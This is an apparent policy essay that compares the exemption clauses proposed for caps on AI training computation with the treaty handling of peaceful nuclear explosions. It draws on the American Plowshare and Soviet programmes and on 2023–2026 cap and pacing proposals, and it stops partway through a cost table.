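# Exemptions from AI training caps and the precedent of peaceful nuclear explosions

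## Nuclear test limits, AI training caps and why anyone wants exemptions

A peaceful nuclear explosion is one that a government sets off for a civil purpose, such as excavating a canal, freeing natural gas from rock or sending out seismic waves to map what lies underground. The diplomats who negotiated limits on nuclear testing from the 1960s to the 1990s had to decide what to do about such explosions, because a civil programme could also serve as cover for weapon tests. Proposals to limit artificial intelligence now raise a similar problem. Some would forbid developers to train an AI system with more than a set amount of computation. A laboratory that wants to exceed that limit for drug discovery or weather forecasting would have a respectable reason to ask for a clause exempting that work.

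Nuclear test limits and AI training caps both ban a large event that looks much the same whatever its purpose. The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty on Underground Nuclear Explosions for Peaceful Purposes*, which prints the 1976 treaty with a short history, states that there is "no essential distinction" between the technology of a nuclear device for peaceful use and that of a weapon. Similarly, a training run for medicine can use the same chips and much of the same software as a run for a chatbot.

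The comparison has one large limit. A nuclear device destroys itself when it explodes, so a second explosion requires a second device. A training run leaves behind a model, a file of numbers that anyone who holds it can copy, run on other machines and train further for other tasks. The copies need not stay with the developer. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, partly because the Chinese companies would have weaker American models to steal or to "distil" (use as teachers for their own models). Nuclear explosions also left data useful to weapon designers, and the protocol to the 1976 treaty aimed to keep civil explosions from providing that benefit. But a designer still has to turn data into a new device, whereas a model already works. An inspector who watches an exempt training run from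 start to finish therefore doesn't see the later uses and further training that the model makes possible.

### What the test treaties did about peaceful explosions

The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned all nuclear explosions, including civil ones, except underground. It allowed underground explosions as long as no radioactive debris crossed the border of the state responsible. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, between the United States and the Soviet Union, limited underground weapon tests to 150 kilotons (a kiloton is the energy of 1,000 tons of TNT). It exempted peaceful explosions from that limit and committed the two governments to negotiate a separate agreement on them. The negotiations took six sessions over 18 months and produced the PNE Treaty of 1976, which governs every nuclear explosion that either country carries out away from its weapon test sites. The Comprehensive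 Test Ban Treaty of 1996, which is not yet in force, bans all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones.

The 1976 negotiators removed most of the exemption from the size limit. According to the U.S. Department of State, a single peaceful explosion could not exceed 150 kilotons, the same limit as for a weapon test. A group explosion, meaning several explosions close together in place and time, could total up to 1,500 kilotons, but it could exceed 150 only if the other side could identify and measure each explosion. The exemption still allowed the two governments to explode devices at canal and gas field sites and to fire large groups. They also agreed to consider single explosions above 150 kilotons at an unspecified later time. Both the 1974 and the 1976 treaties entered into force only on 11 December 1990.

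### Training runs, FLOP and caps

Current AI models consist of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer combines with an input to produce an output. A training run is the computation that sets or changes those parameters. The computer takes a piece of training data, calculates the model's output, measures the error and adjusts each parameter slightly to reduce it. It then repeats these steps for piece after piece of data. Each addition or multiplication is one floating-point operation, or FLOP, and the total number of FLOP is the usual measure of a run's size.

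For language models there is a handy estimate. Every token of text (a short word or part of one) costs about two operations per parameter to calculate the output and about four more to calculate the corrections, which gives

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ FLOP. A chip performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would need about 32 years to do this, while a thousand such chips running at full speed would need less than 12 days.

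A training cap forbids training runs above a stated number of FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, draft one that would forbid runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. They chose to limit computation largely because inspectors could get access to the hardware. The chips are expensive and specialised, and a frontier developer needs thousands of them.

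FLOP is a poorer measure than the kiloton, though. An explosion of 150 kilotons releases the same energy today as it did in 1976, whereas a run of 10²⁴ FLOP yields a more capable model each year because algorithms and data improve, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. It is also getting harder to decide which operations to count. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo 2025) pointed out that lawmakers in several jurisdictions had assumed that progress comes from larger pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Companies were by then also turning to other methods, such as having a model reason at length before it answers. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, pretraining made up 90 to 99 per cent of training computation when the European Union drafted its AI Act. Developers have since come to rely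 more on later stages of training, synthetic data and distillation, and current rules often don't count the computation these use. Anyone who writes a cap has to decide which computation counts, and that decision also affects any exemption from the cap.

A cap of this kind limits size, so an inspector needs only one number to apply it. A purpose exemption depends on what the training run is for, which can't be determined from a count of operations. Seismometers have the same limitation, since they measure how large an explosion was but not whether it was meant to extract gas.

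Some recent proposals write purpose into the main rule instead of leaving it to exemptions. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI companies disclose how they divide their computation among uses, that an independent auditor verify the figures, and that the share spent on making models more capable be limited. In its worked example, that share falls from 64 to 19 per cent, while the share for serving customers rises from 19 to 51 per cent. The paper roughly estimates that limiting the capability share to 15 per cent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve their successors, by a year. The auditor would have to sort all of a company's work by purpose under such a rule, whereas a training cap with exemptions requires sorting only the few runs above the cap. A mistake about one of those runs could do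 more harm, however.

### Where proposed caps stand in December 2026

No international cap on training runs is in force. The EU's AI Act uses training FLOP to identify models whose developers have extra duties, and President Biden's now-defunct executive order on AI used it to trigger reporting, but neither made large runs illegal. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for the agreement they propose does not yet exist. In September 2026 President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that America must stay ahead of China, as Hsiao (2026) reported in *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend*. The executive who had proposed slowing down conceded that a verifiable US-Chinese limit might not be achievable.

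Instead, there are proposals and voluntary steps called "pacing". The broad idea is to choose how fast AI develops rather than to halt it, but Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what the word means in practice.

On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. They suggest perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, as the measure. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they do not say where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance or what would happen to companies that broke the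 rules. Their OpenAI post, *People must remain in control of the future*, opens with reasons to keep building smarter AI, including scientific discovery and treatments for disease, that an applicant for an exemption would also give.

A limit set in perplexity might need fewer exemptions than a cap set in FLOP. A weather model predicts no text, so the limit would not affect it, however much computation it used. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic on 4 December by publishing the company's record of pretraining loss, which is perplexity in another form, and offering to work on shared measures. He also objected that loss misses much of what makes a model capable, is easy to game and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. In that later stage of training, a model learns, among other things, to write code and solve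 science problems. Pretraining loss does not measure what is learned then, so a company that had reached its limit could go on adding ability through reinforcement learning.

Anthropic has meanwhile imposed a small limit on itself. It will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, and it has postponed its next pretraining run from November to January, as The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a stop or pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, and asks for legislation that includes speed limits. Exemptions matter less under a rule that only delays development, because a developer exempt from a 14-day wait gains only 14 days.

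The closest thing to a legal basis for a cap is an unpassed American bill, the SAFE AI Act. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office announced its outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), and a discussion draft followed about two weeks later. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the draft would allow the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to hold companies to limits on how fast capabilities grow or "on inputs to the development of frontier models". Computation is such an input, so officials could presumably use the clause to set a training cap. They would then face requests for exemptions, though not soon, because most of the draft's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

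### What the writer of an exemption has to settle

The only benefits that count in favor of an exemption are those that require exceeding the limit. Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, people could keep using existing AI systems, and developers could still train new ones below the cap. Scher and colleagues accept that the world would still forgo some beneficial AI. In medicine, for example, the benefit to weigh against the risk is therefore only what existing models and smaller training runs could not provide, rather than AI's whole contribution.

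Then somebody has to define the exempt activity so that applicants with other plans cannot qualify. This is hard enough that some authors try to avoid it. Lifland and colleagues would require AI companies to devote a minimum share of their computation, for example 25 per cent, to safety work, but they do not want auditors to judge which research is really about safety. Auditors would instead check that the company published all code and results from that share, with limited exceptions. A company would have little reason to secretly use the share for capabilities work if its competitors would get the results. It is less clear whether a similar condition would suit an exempt training run, since publishing the model would spread what the cap is meant to limit.

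A definition is of little use if nobody can tell whether the work matches it. The 1976 treaty gave each government the right to send observers to some of the other's explosions, but the observers could mostly measure only yield. Similarly, the size of a training run may be much easier to verify than its purpose.

Someone must also have the power to approve exempt projects. Under the PNE Treaty, each government decided for itself, but had to give the other notice, information and access. The SAFE AI Act draft would put an American agency in charge of any bounds it set, and OpenAI's proposal does not settle who would decide. The choice matters because the party best able to understand an exempt project is often the one that wants to carry it out.

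The last question is whether anyone can withdraw an exemption. The 1976 PNE Treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union ran for renewable five-year terms, but neither side could leave it while the Threshold Test Ban Treaty remained in force, so neither could keep the weapon limit and drop the conditions on civil explosions. An agreement to end civil explosions altogether would have prevented the next one. A regulator who cancels an exemption for AI training can likewise prevent the next run, but the models from earlier runs remain. The permit would therefore have to fix in advance who may hold the model, what they may use it for and when they must delete it.

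## Weighing the benefits of peaceful explosions: the American and Soviet programmes

The United States and the Soviet Union carried out about 150 peaceful nuclear explosions between 1961 and 1988. People who ask for an exemption usually have only forecasts, but these programmes produced results from gas wells, oil fields, reservoirs and storage caverns, some of which stayed in use for years. Their benefits depend both on whether the explosions worked and on whether engineers could have done the same job with steel tanks or ordinary explosives.

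### Project Plowshare and the plan for a new canal

The American programme grew out of the Suez crisis. After Egypt took over the Suez Canal in 1956, Harold Brown, a physicist at the nuclear weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, wondered whether nuclear explosives could dig another canal (Pell 2023, *“Peaceful” nuclear explosives?*). Speakers at a Livermore meeting in February 1957 presented 24 papers on civil uses. That June the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the agency responsible for both American nuclear weapons and civil nuclear power, set up Project Plowshare (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *The Plowshare Program*). The AEC named the project after the biblical prophecy about beating swords into ploughshares and put it under its division of military application.

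Nuclear explosives were attractive because a small device could release a great deal of energy cheaply. A device exploded at shallow depth blows out the ground above it and leaves a crater, but it also throws radioactive debris into the air. A device exploded deep underground melts and vaporises the surrounding rock to form a cavity. In most rock the roof then collapses, leaving a tall "chimney" of rubble and a network of cracks through which oil or gas can flow. In salt the cavity may stay open and can then serve as a tank. Digging seemed to offer the biggest savings. *Nuclear Excavation of a Sea-Level Isthmian Canal* (1964) estimated that nuclear explosives could cut the excavation costs of a canal across Central America by as much as 90 per cent, and its total cost by about 65 per cent.

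The first Plowshare test, Gnome, took place on 10 December 1961 in a salt bed near Carlsbad, New Mexico. The AEC wanted to find out, among other things, whether it could recover an explosion's heat to generate electricity. More than 400 observers watched a 3.1-kiloton device explode about 360 metres underground. The planners had overlooked water trapped in the salt. According to *We're Going to Work Miracles* (2024), an article in the Science History Institute's magazine *Distillations*, the water flashed to steam and burst through a tunnel that should have sealed itself. Radioactive steam billowed around the observers, and officials closed the exits until crews had washed the cars.

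Sedan followed on 6 July 1962 at the Nevada test site. At 104 kilotons it was the programme's largest explosion, and it left a crater 100 metres deep and 390 metres across, so the digging itself worked. But the wind carried radioactive dust as far as South Dakota and Illinois. Iodine-131, a fission product that collects in the thyroid gland, especially in children, turned up in milk in Utah. Distillations reports that Utah officials vowed to take contaminated food off the market and bill the AEC.

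From 1958 the AEC planned Project Chariot, which would blast a harbour out of the coast at Cape Thompson in north-western Alaska. Edward Teller, Livermore's director and Plowshare's best-known advocate, promoted the harbour as a way to develop the region's coal. Even without any radiation, it would have served hardly anyone. Local Inuit and Inupiat people pointed out that the sea there was frozen for nine months of the year and that only dog teams could reach the coal. Biologists under contract to the AEC then found that fallout from earlier weapon tests had already passed from lichen to caribou, and from caribou to the people who ate them. By 1962 the project was on indefinite hold.

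A canal at least had a customer, because the Panama Canal's operators had long been interested in one at sea level. Congress authorised $17.5 million in 1964 for a commission to study routes and methods. *The Nuclear Testing Program*, an account of American testing, puts the nuclear option in Panama at about 250 explosions with a total yield of 120 megatons (120 million tons of TNT), an average of 480 kilotons each, which is more than four times the yield of Sedan. The authorities would have had to evacuate 16,000 square kilometres, an area about a fifth the size of Panama, for the whole operation and several months afterwards.

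Plowshare's designers made progress on fallout. They used nine tests to develop an explosive that got nearly all its energy from fusion, which leaves much less radioactivity than fission. With that design, a cratering explosion would release fewer fission products than a 20-ton fission explosion creates, according to *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions* by Nordyke (1998), a former director of a research centre at Livermore. Cleaner devices didn't solve the legal problem of debris crossing borders. AEC chairman Glenn Seaborg told the Senate that digging a canal through a small country would be impossible without renegotiating the Limited Test Ban Treaty.

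The craters also had to keep their shape. Ernest Graves, an Army engineer who worked on nuclear excavation at Livermore, recalled in the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs* that the method would save money only if a row of explosions left a clean ditch that needed no more work. Leading soil experts judged that much of one Panama route ran through clay shale, where a nuclear crater would not be stable. In December 1968, a cratering test called Schooner released radioactivity beyond the test site, and officials approved no more cratering tests.

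The commission advised in 1970 that no decision about a canal should assume nuclear excavation would be available. It had also found that traffic would not outgrow the existing canal until 1995, so a new one was not urgently needed, however cheaply nuclear explosives might have dug it.

### Gas that nobody could sell

By 1967 Plowshare's leaders were shifting their effort to natural gas. They hoped to use nuclear explosions to free gas from rock too dense for it to flow through. The explosions would be deep underground, where the rock could contain most of the radioactivity. The AEC and private companies tried the method three times.

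| Test | Explosive | Effect on gas production | Initial tritium in the gas (microcuries per litre) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gasbuggy, New Mexico, 1967 | 29 kilotons | Six to eight times earlier rates | 0.7 |
| Rulison, Colorado, 1969 | 40 kilotons | Nearly 6 million cubic metres in a month | 0.175 |
| Rio Blanco, Colorado, 1973 | Three of 33 kilotons in one well | Cavities failed to join; no gas in the top one | 0.028 |

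The companies never sold any of this gas. It contained tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, which they could not filter out. Nordyke, who gives the tritium levels in the table, cites an estimate that someone cooking in an unvented kitchen with gas at 0.01 microcuries per litre would receive 1.3 millirem a year, less than 1 per cent of the natural background dose. If the dose rises in proportion to the tritium level, undiluted gas from Gasbuggy would have given about 90 millirem a year and gas from Rio Blanco less than 4. The designers had therefore eliminated most of the tritium by the third test. But technicians then found strontium-90, a more dangerous fission product, in the Rio Blanco gas, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to allow its sale.

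It is less certain that clean gas would have paid. The World Nuclear Association's *Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* says the wells produced enough to be commercially viable if tritium had not ruled out sales, but the cost figures make that hard to believe. Distillations reports that a study for the National Science Foundation found that Rulison cost nearly $11 million and yielded gas worth at most $1.5 million. By 1974 the three projects had cost about $82 million, and officials estimated that 25 years of production would recover only 15 to 40 per cent of it, according to the Nevada National Security Site, the former Nevada Test Site. Those sums include the cost of developing the technique, so later wells would presumably have been cheaper. But the method would have needed hundreds of wells to matter, and the companies that might have paid for them were losing interest.

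One reason was that industrial sponsors had to bear a growing share of the cost. The government at first asked them for half the field costs of an experiment, then raised the share to 90 per cent after Gasbuggy. Austral Oil, the sponsor of Rulison, paid nearly double the original estimate and got nothing back.

Public opposition was also growing, independently of any accident. In 1967 the Columbia Gas company proposed Project Ketch, a 24-kiloton explosion under a state forest in Pennsylvania to create storage for natural gas. Residents organised against it, and a local union gave county officials a petition with 4,600 signatures. The company had stressed the benefits to the local economy, but a headline in the Renovo Daily Record read, "If Successful, 'Ketch' will Employ 2 to 4 Men." Pell recounts that Columbia Gas withdrew its application for the site in 1968, within three months of a hostile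 public meeting.

Companies later returned to the Rulison gas field without nuclear explosives. By August 2009 regulators had issued 84 drilling permits within five kilometres of the test site, according to the World Nuclear Association.

Rio Blanco was the last Plowshare test, and the government formally ended the programme in 1977. According to Distillations, it had by then spent about $700 million and set off 35 devices in 27 tests. Nordyke counts 28 tests, of which 12 were field experiments and 16, more than half, were for developing better nuclear explosives. Only four of the field experiments took place away from the Nevada test site.

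### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union started later but ran a much larger programme. From 1965 to 1988, it carried out 122 explosions with 128 devices under "Program No. 7 – Nuclear Explosions for the National Economy" and explored 13 uses. Yields ranged from 0.01 to 140 kilotons, but most were between 2 and 20. Nordyke's count breaks down as follows.

| Use | Explosions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
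| Deep seismic sounding | 39 | Regular use; mapped rock to depths of 200 to 300 km |
| Underground storage | 25 | Regular use; water ruined six of the 23 cavities at the three main sites |
| Oil and gas production | 21 | Higher output where figures exist; serious contamination at one oil field |
| Producing heavy elements | 13 | Results unpublished; some may have been weapon tests |
| Craters and dams | 10 | One working reservoir; canal abandoned |
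| Runaway gas wells | 5 | Four sealed, one failure |
| Other experiments | 9 | Included ore breaking, waste disposal and coal-mine safety |

Other sources, including the World Nuclear Association, give 124 explosions. Part of the difference may come from a seismic event in the Komi region on 19 July 1982. Some Russian geoscientists list it as a peaceful explosion called "Komipetroleum", but the Russian atomic energy ministry doesn't, and Nordyke leaves it out. Adding it would bring the total only to 123. Only general explanations exist for the rest of the difference: the programme was secret, some tests involved several simultaneous explosions, and some took place alongside weapon tests. Totals of about 156 also include roughly 30 explosions used to develop devices for the programme.

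#### Reservoirs and the Pechora-Kama canal

The first explosion in the Soviet programme, Chagan, was also its largest. On 15 January 1965 engineers set off a 140-kiloton device beneath a dry river bed in Kazakhstan, at the edge of the Semipalatinsk weapon test site. They wanted the rim of the crater to dam the river when it flowed in spring, and it did. The crater, 408 metres across, held 6.4 million cubic metres of water, and another 10 million collected behind the rim. Efim Slavskiy, the minister in charge of the Soviet nuclear weapons programme, was reportedly the first to swim there. Nordyke wrote in 1998 that herders still used the water for their cattle.

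About a fifth of Chagan's radioactivity escaped into the air, however, and both Japan and the United States detected some of it over Japan. The American government suspected that a large weapon test had leaked and asked for an explanation. Soviet officials replied that too little had escaped to have fallen outside the country. Soviet planners saw a need for more than 50 such reservoirs in dry regions but never built another like Chagan.

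Three explosions on the Mangyshlak Plateau near the Caspian Sea, in 1969 and 1970, also count as reservoir experiments. They released no radioactivity, and two left shallow craters, which nobody seems to have tried to fill. Russian newspapers later reported that the military had really been looking for a place to test very large weapons. The reports remain unconfirmed, but Nordyke finds them consistent with the history of Soviet testing. The army needed such a site at the time and opened one on the Arctic islands of Novaya Zemlya in 1972.

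The main Soviet excavation project was a canal to carry water from the Pechora River, which flows north to the Arctic, into the Kama and on to the shrinking Caspian Sea. Planners wanted to dig the middle 65 kilometres with several hundred nuclear explosives, and expected this to cost between a third and a half as much as ordinary construction. In 1971 the Taiga test tried the method in wet, loose ground at the canal's southern end. Three 15-kiloton devices placed in a row blew out a trench 700 metres long, but its sides slumped until it was only 10 to 15 metres deep. The United States and Sweden, among other countries, detected the fallout and protested.

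Soviet negotiators continued to cite the canal, their main reason for insisting on a high limit for group explosions in the PNE Treaty. By the mid-1980s the government had largely given up its plans to divert northern rivers, because scientists and officials feared the effects on climate and ecology. No group explosion ever came close to the treaty's limit.

#### Gas-well fires and storage caverns

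The most dramatic success was putting out a gas-well fire at Urtabulak in Uzbekistan. Drillers lost control of the well in December 1963, and it burned for almost three years, losing more than 12 million cubic metres of gas a day. After other methods had failed, engineers drilled a slanting hole to within about 35 metres of the well, at a depth of some 1,500 metres, and exploded a 30-kiloton nuclear device in it on 30 September 1966. The shock squeezed the well shut, and the flame went out 23 seconds later.

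They sealed a second well in 1968 and two more in 1972, but an attempt in the Arctic in 1981 failed, perhaps because they did not know exactly where the well ran. The World Nuclear Association lists one of the 1972 explosions, in Ukraine, as unsuccessful, but elsewhere it counts only one failure among the five. Nordyke thinks methods available in the United States might have closed the wells without nuclear explosives. If so, the Soviet Union could have brought in better equipment or expertise instead.

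Storing gas condensate seemed a more dependable use of nuclear explosions. Several Soviet gas fields produced this valuable mixture of light hydrocarbons along with corrosive hydrogen sulphide, so storing it above ground required expensive pressure tanks made of corrosion-resistant metal. A nuclear explosion in deep salt could create a cavity of tens of thousands of cubic metres, which engineers could then reach through the hole they had drilled for the device. Two cavities near Orenburg went into use in 1974. Larger groups followed at Astrakhan, with 15 explosions from 1980 to 1984, and at Karachaganak in Kazakhstan, with six. The cavities reportedly allowed the Astrakhan gas plant to start up significantly earlier than it could have with ordinary storage.

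In 1987, however, engineers noticed that six empty cavities at Astrakhan were closing up. The surrounding salt had shrunk them by as much as 40 per cent. The walls cracked and five of the six filled with water, as did one at Karachaganak. About a quarter of the cavities were lost within a few years, a poor record for stores that have to stay sealed indefinitely. Leaks are dangerous because most of an explosion's radioactivity lies in salt that melted and set again at the bottom of the cavity. Water dissolves that salt and can carry the radioactivity into whatever the cavity holds, or up to the surface.

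#### Mapping the deep Earth

Geologists used more explosions than anyone else. They already set off chemical charges and timed the waves that returned from below, whose speed reveals the kind of rock they have passed through. This let them study the Earth's crust to a depth of 30 or 40 kilometres. From 1971 the geology ministry used nuclear explosions of up to 22 kilotons, usually three or four along a line 1,500 to 4,000 kilometres long, with hundreds of portable seismometers in between, many of them delivered by helicopter. The nuclear explosions let geologists study the Earth to a depth of 200 to 300 kilometres.

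The atomic energy ministry says the surveys helped to confirm about 20 gas and condensate deposits in Siberia. Nordyke expects their main value to be scientific. Of all the Soviet uses, this one was probably the hardest to replace at the time, because chemical charges did not reach nearly as deep. The geologists could also record underground weapons tests, and to some extent they did, but those all took place at a few fixed sites.

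Sounding also caused one of the programme's worst leaks. In August 1978 the crew preparing an explosion called Kraton-3 in Siberia melted some of the frozen ground around the hole, and the seal failed. Radioactive gas and steam escaped and drifted 150 kilometres over uninhabited forest and tundra. A two-kilometre exclusion zone remained even after a clean-up.

#### Oil, gas and waste

Soviet attempts to raise oil and gas production went better than the American ones. Three oil projects with published results raised output about 40 to 80 per cent above earlier forecasts. At a Siberian gas field, one well's output rose from at most 5,000 cubic metres a day to more than 100,000, and oil came up as well. The rock there was limestone and dolomite, whereas the American gas lay mostly in shale, which may explain the difference. The work at that field was worth 100 million roubles, according to a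 Soviet calculation.

Soviet engineers fired two explosions at the Osinskii oil field near Perm in 1969, and the benefit came with contamination. By 1978, radioactive caesium and strontium had appeared in nearby wells. Ten years later the contamination had spread to about 65 production wells and threatened a reservoir and the Kama River, according to A. Yanshin, who chaired the Russian Academy of Sciences' council on problems of the biosphere. The atomic energy ministry maintained that the oil was about as clean as oil from its first project, but conceded that refineries in the region would not take it.

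Two explosions near the city of Sterlitamak made deep wells for industrial waste. Between 1976 and 1993 a soda factory pumped more than 23 million cubic metres of waste into one, and an oil refinery used the other for toxic waste that would have clogged a normal well. Monitoring found no waste in the water-bearing layers above. Nordyke considers this one of the most useful applications and is puzzled that nobody repeated it. The scientists who proposed it meant it as a temporary measure until industry developed better waste treatment, so the alternative was to build treatment plants sooner.

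The smaller experiments are difficult to judge. Two explosions on the Kola Peninsula broke up phosphate ore cheaply, but in 1994 the extracted ore still could not be taken to the refinery because there was no road. A 0.3-kiloton explosion in a Ukrainian coal mine in 1979 was meant to prevent sudden bursts of rock and gas. The ministry reported fewer and weaker bursts, but the mine's director later said the explosion had done practically no good.

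Some of the 122 explosions may not have had a civil purpose. The 13 classed under heavy elements include seven in a salt dome north of the Caspian Sea, from 1976 to 1979, whose purpose the ministry has never explained. In four of them, two or three devices went off at once in the same hole. Because of this, Nordyke thinks they may have been weapon tests moved from Semipalatinsk, though the engineers could also have wanted the cavities for later use.

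### Why the Soviet programme reached regular use

In the US Army Corps of Engineers' *Ernest Graves*, Graves said in retrospect that the Soviet programme had perhaps been more successful, because the Soviets had a great deal of land and did not have "the same public problems that we have". His explanation is correct but incomplete. Soviet authorities kept the programme secret and seldom told people about nearby explosions, even one inside a working coal mine. Residents of Alaska and Pennsylvania could organise, and from 1970 American law required the AEC to publish an environmental statement and invite comments. Once Soviet censorship eased in the late 1980s, newspapers and environmental groups began to attack the programme there too.

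Money mattered as much as secrecy. The gas, oil and geology ministries sponsored Soviet explosions without having to win over private investors or customers. An American company had to pay most of the field costs of its experiment and then find customers willing to buy the gas.

The kind of use also mattered. More than half of the Soviet explosions were for seismic sounding or storage, neither of which needed a product that had been in contact with fresh explosion debris. Oil and gas stimulation gave good results, but the Soviet Union never used it on an industrial scale. Nordyke suspects the same obstacles as in the United States: the method would have needed very many explosions to affect national output, and people did not want a product with any added radioactivity.

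Regular use is therefore evidence that ministries found the explosions convenient, but not that the country gained by them. The Soviet government published no full accounts. Nordyke nevertheless describes the data on the programme as quite favourable, though he notes that only a small part is public. His main reservation comes from James Schlesinger, who joined the AEC in 1971. Schlesinger saw that peaceful explosions could matter economically only if there were a great many of them, and that every site could expose people nearby to radioactivity. Russia has more than 100 such sites, and Nordyke thinks somebody will have to restrict and monitor them forever. That continuing cost makes an early saving on storage tanks or oil wells look smaller.

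After the Soviet moratorium of 1989 stopped the explosions, industry did little to bring them back. In 1991 a private company called Chetek, reportedly founded by scientists from the Arzamas weapons laboratory, offered to destroy Russia's chemical weapons with nuclear explosions on Novaya Zemlya. Russia needed a way to destroy these weapons because it had no working plant for doing so at the time. Chetek failed to get permission for a demonstration and seems to have disappeared by the end of 1993.

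### Plowshare in the argument over a test ban

American officials were using Plowshare to argue for an exemption in 1958, more than three years before its first test. As President Eisenhower prepared to announce a suspension of nuclear testing, John McCone, the AEC's chairman, asked him to exempt fully contained underground explosions for peaceful purposes, according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*. McCone mentioned extracting oil from Canada's Athabasca sands and recovering heat from salt domes, and suggested agreement and inspection through the United Nations. Eisenhower replied that he had been looking for a way to allow this, but that the diplomat James Wadsworth thought an exemption would prevent the United States from making the political gains it sought.

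McCone said his commission had strong feelings about the halt but would accept the president's decision. He wanted an exception but did not try to prevent the halt itself. A draft of the president's statement, in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation with the President*, also gave civil uses as a reason for the laboratories to continue their research.

Teller told a Senate subcommittee in March 1958 that inspectors could be sure an explosion was peaceful only if they opened the device and looked inside, which would reveal closely guarded secrets. According to Nordyke, this was one of many reasons he gave against a test ban. Teller's own laboratory was planning peaceful explosions at the time. That September, Vasiliy Emelyanov, the chief Soviet delegate at a Geneva conference on atomic energy, called Plowshare a "cover" for avoiding a halt to weapon tests.

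This evidence shows that Plowshare was useful to opponents of a ban, but not that they invented it for that purpose. From September 1961 the United States was openly testing weapons again, and the 1963 treaty left it free to do so underground. It did not need to disguise weapons tests as civil ones, yet the AEC kept funding Plowshare for more than ten years. Teller and his colleagues probably believed in the benefits they promised.

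The two governments had swapped positions on peaceful explosions by the time they negotiated the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974. Plowshare was fading, and American negotiators wanted the same limit for civil explosions as for weapon tests. The Soviet side, whose programme was growing, asked for a higher limit. The Soviet representative, Igor Morokhov, was a senior atomic energy official and one of the country's leading advocates of peaceful explosions.

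## Weighing the benefits of exempt training runs: what a cap would stop

Soviet negotiators wanted a high limit for civil explosions because they were still planning a canal that would need large ones. A laboratory likewise needs an exemption from a training cap only if it plans a run above the cap. Published proposals set the cap between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop some of the leading models in biology, and their developers would have good reason to apply for exemptions. Those developers could do training runs hundreds of times larger before they reached a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP.

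### Caps from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through its hardware, four of which give figures for a cap. Scher and colleagues would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP, with a lower limit of 10²³ for further training of existing models. *A Narrow Path*, a 2025 plan by Andrea Miotti and others, sets its ban at 10²⁷, as does the physicist Anthony Aguirre in the *Appendixes* to *Keep the Future Human*.

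The figure of 10²⁵ is less firm. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes preventing all training above a threshold, but its discussion of thresholds gives 10²⁵ only as an example of a ceiling that brings closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap and Barten nevertheless list that ceiling as a ban, although Koopmanschap worked on both papers.

| Proposal | Ban on training runs above | Lighter rules |
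|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring above 10²² |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP (possibly only closer scrutiny) | None given |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ FLOP | Licence above 10²⁵ |
| Keep the Future Human | 10²⁷ FLOP | Registration above 10²⁵ |

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief for national governments by the campaign group ControlAI, also includes the licence above 10²⁵. Applicants would have to present detailed plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting down a dangerous system. A scientific developer could therefore face a lot of paperwork well below the cap.

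Some advocates of a cap now accept a much higher one than they did in 2023. *Taking control* (2023) called for a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, which it described as around the size of ChatGPT, and Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed the same figure. *A Narrow Path*, with Miotti as its lead author, would allow runs a thousand times larger.

Nobody can derive the right cap from evidence, because nobody knows how much computation it takes to train a dangerous model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Scher and colleagues work, says so in explaining why it chose 10²⁴. It compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. The case for exemptions starts from MIRI's concession that a cap set too low would "leave a huge amount of value on the table".

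### What a cap means in chips, time and money

Scher and colleagues rate the H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, at 989 trillion operations a second (989 TFLOP/s). Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another, so suppose they achieve 40 per cent of that rate. A cluster of 1,000 chips then performs

1,000 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

It reaches 10²⁴ FLOP after about 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days. To reach 10²⁷ it would have to run for 80 years.

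| Cap | Time on 1,000 H100s | H100s needed to finish in 100 days | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
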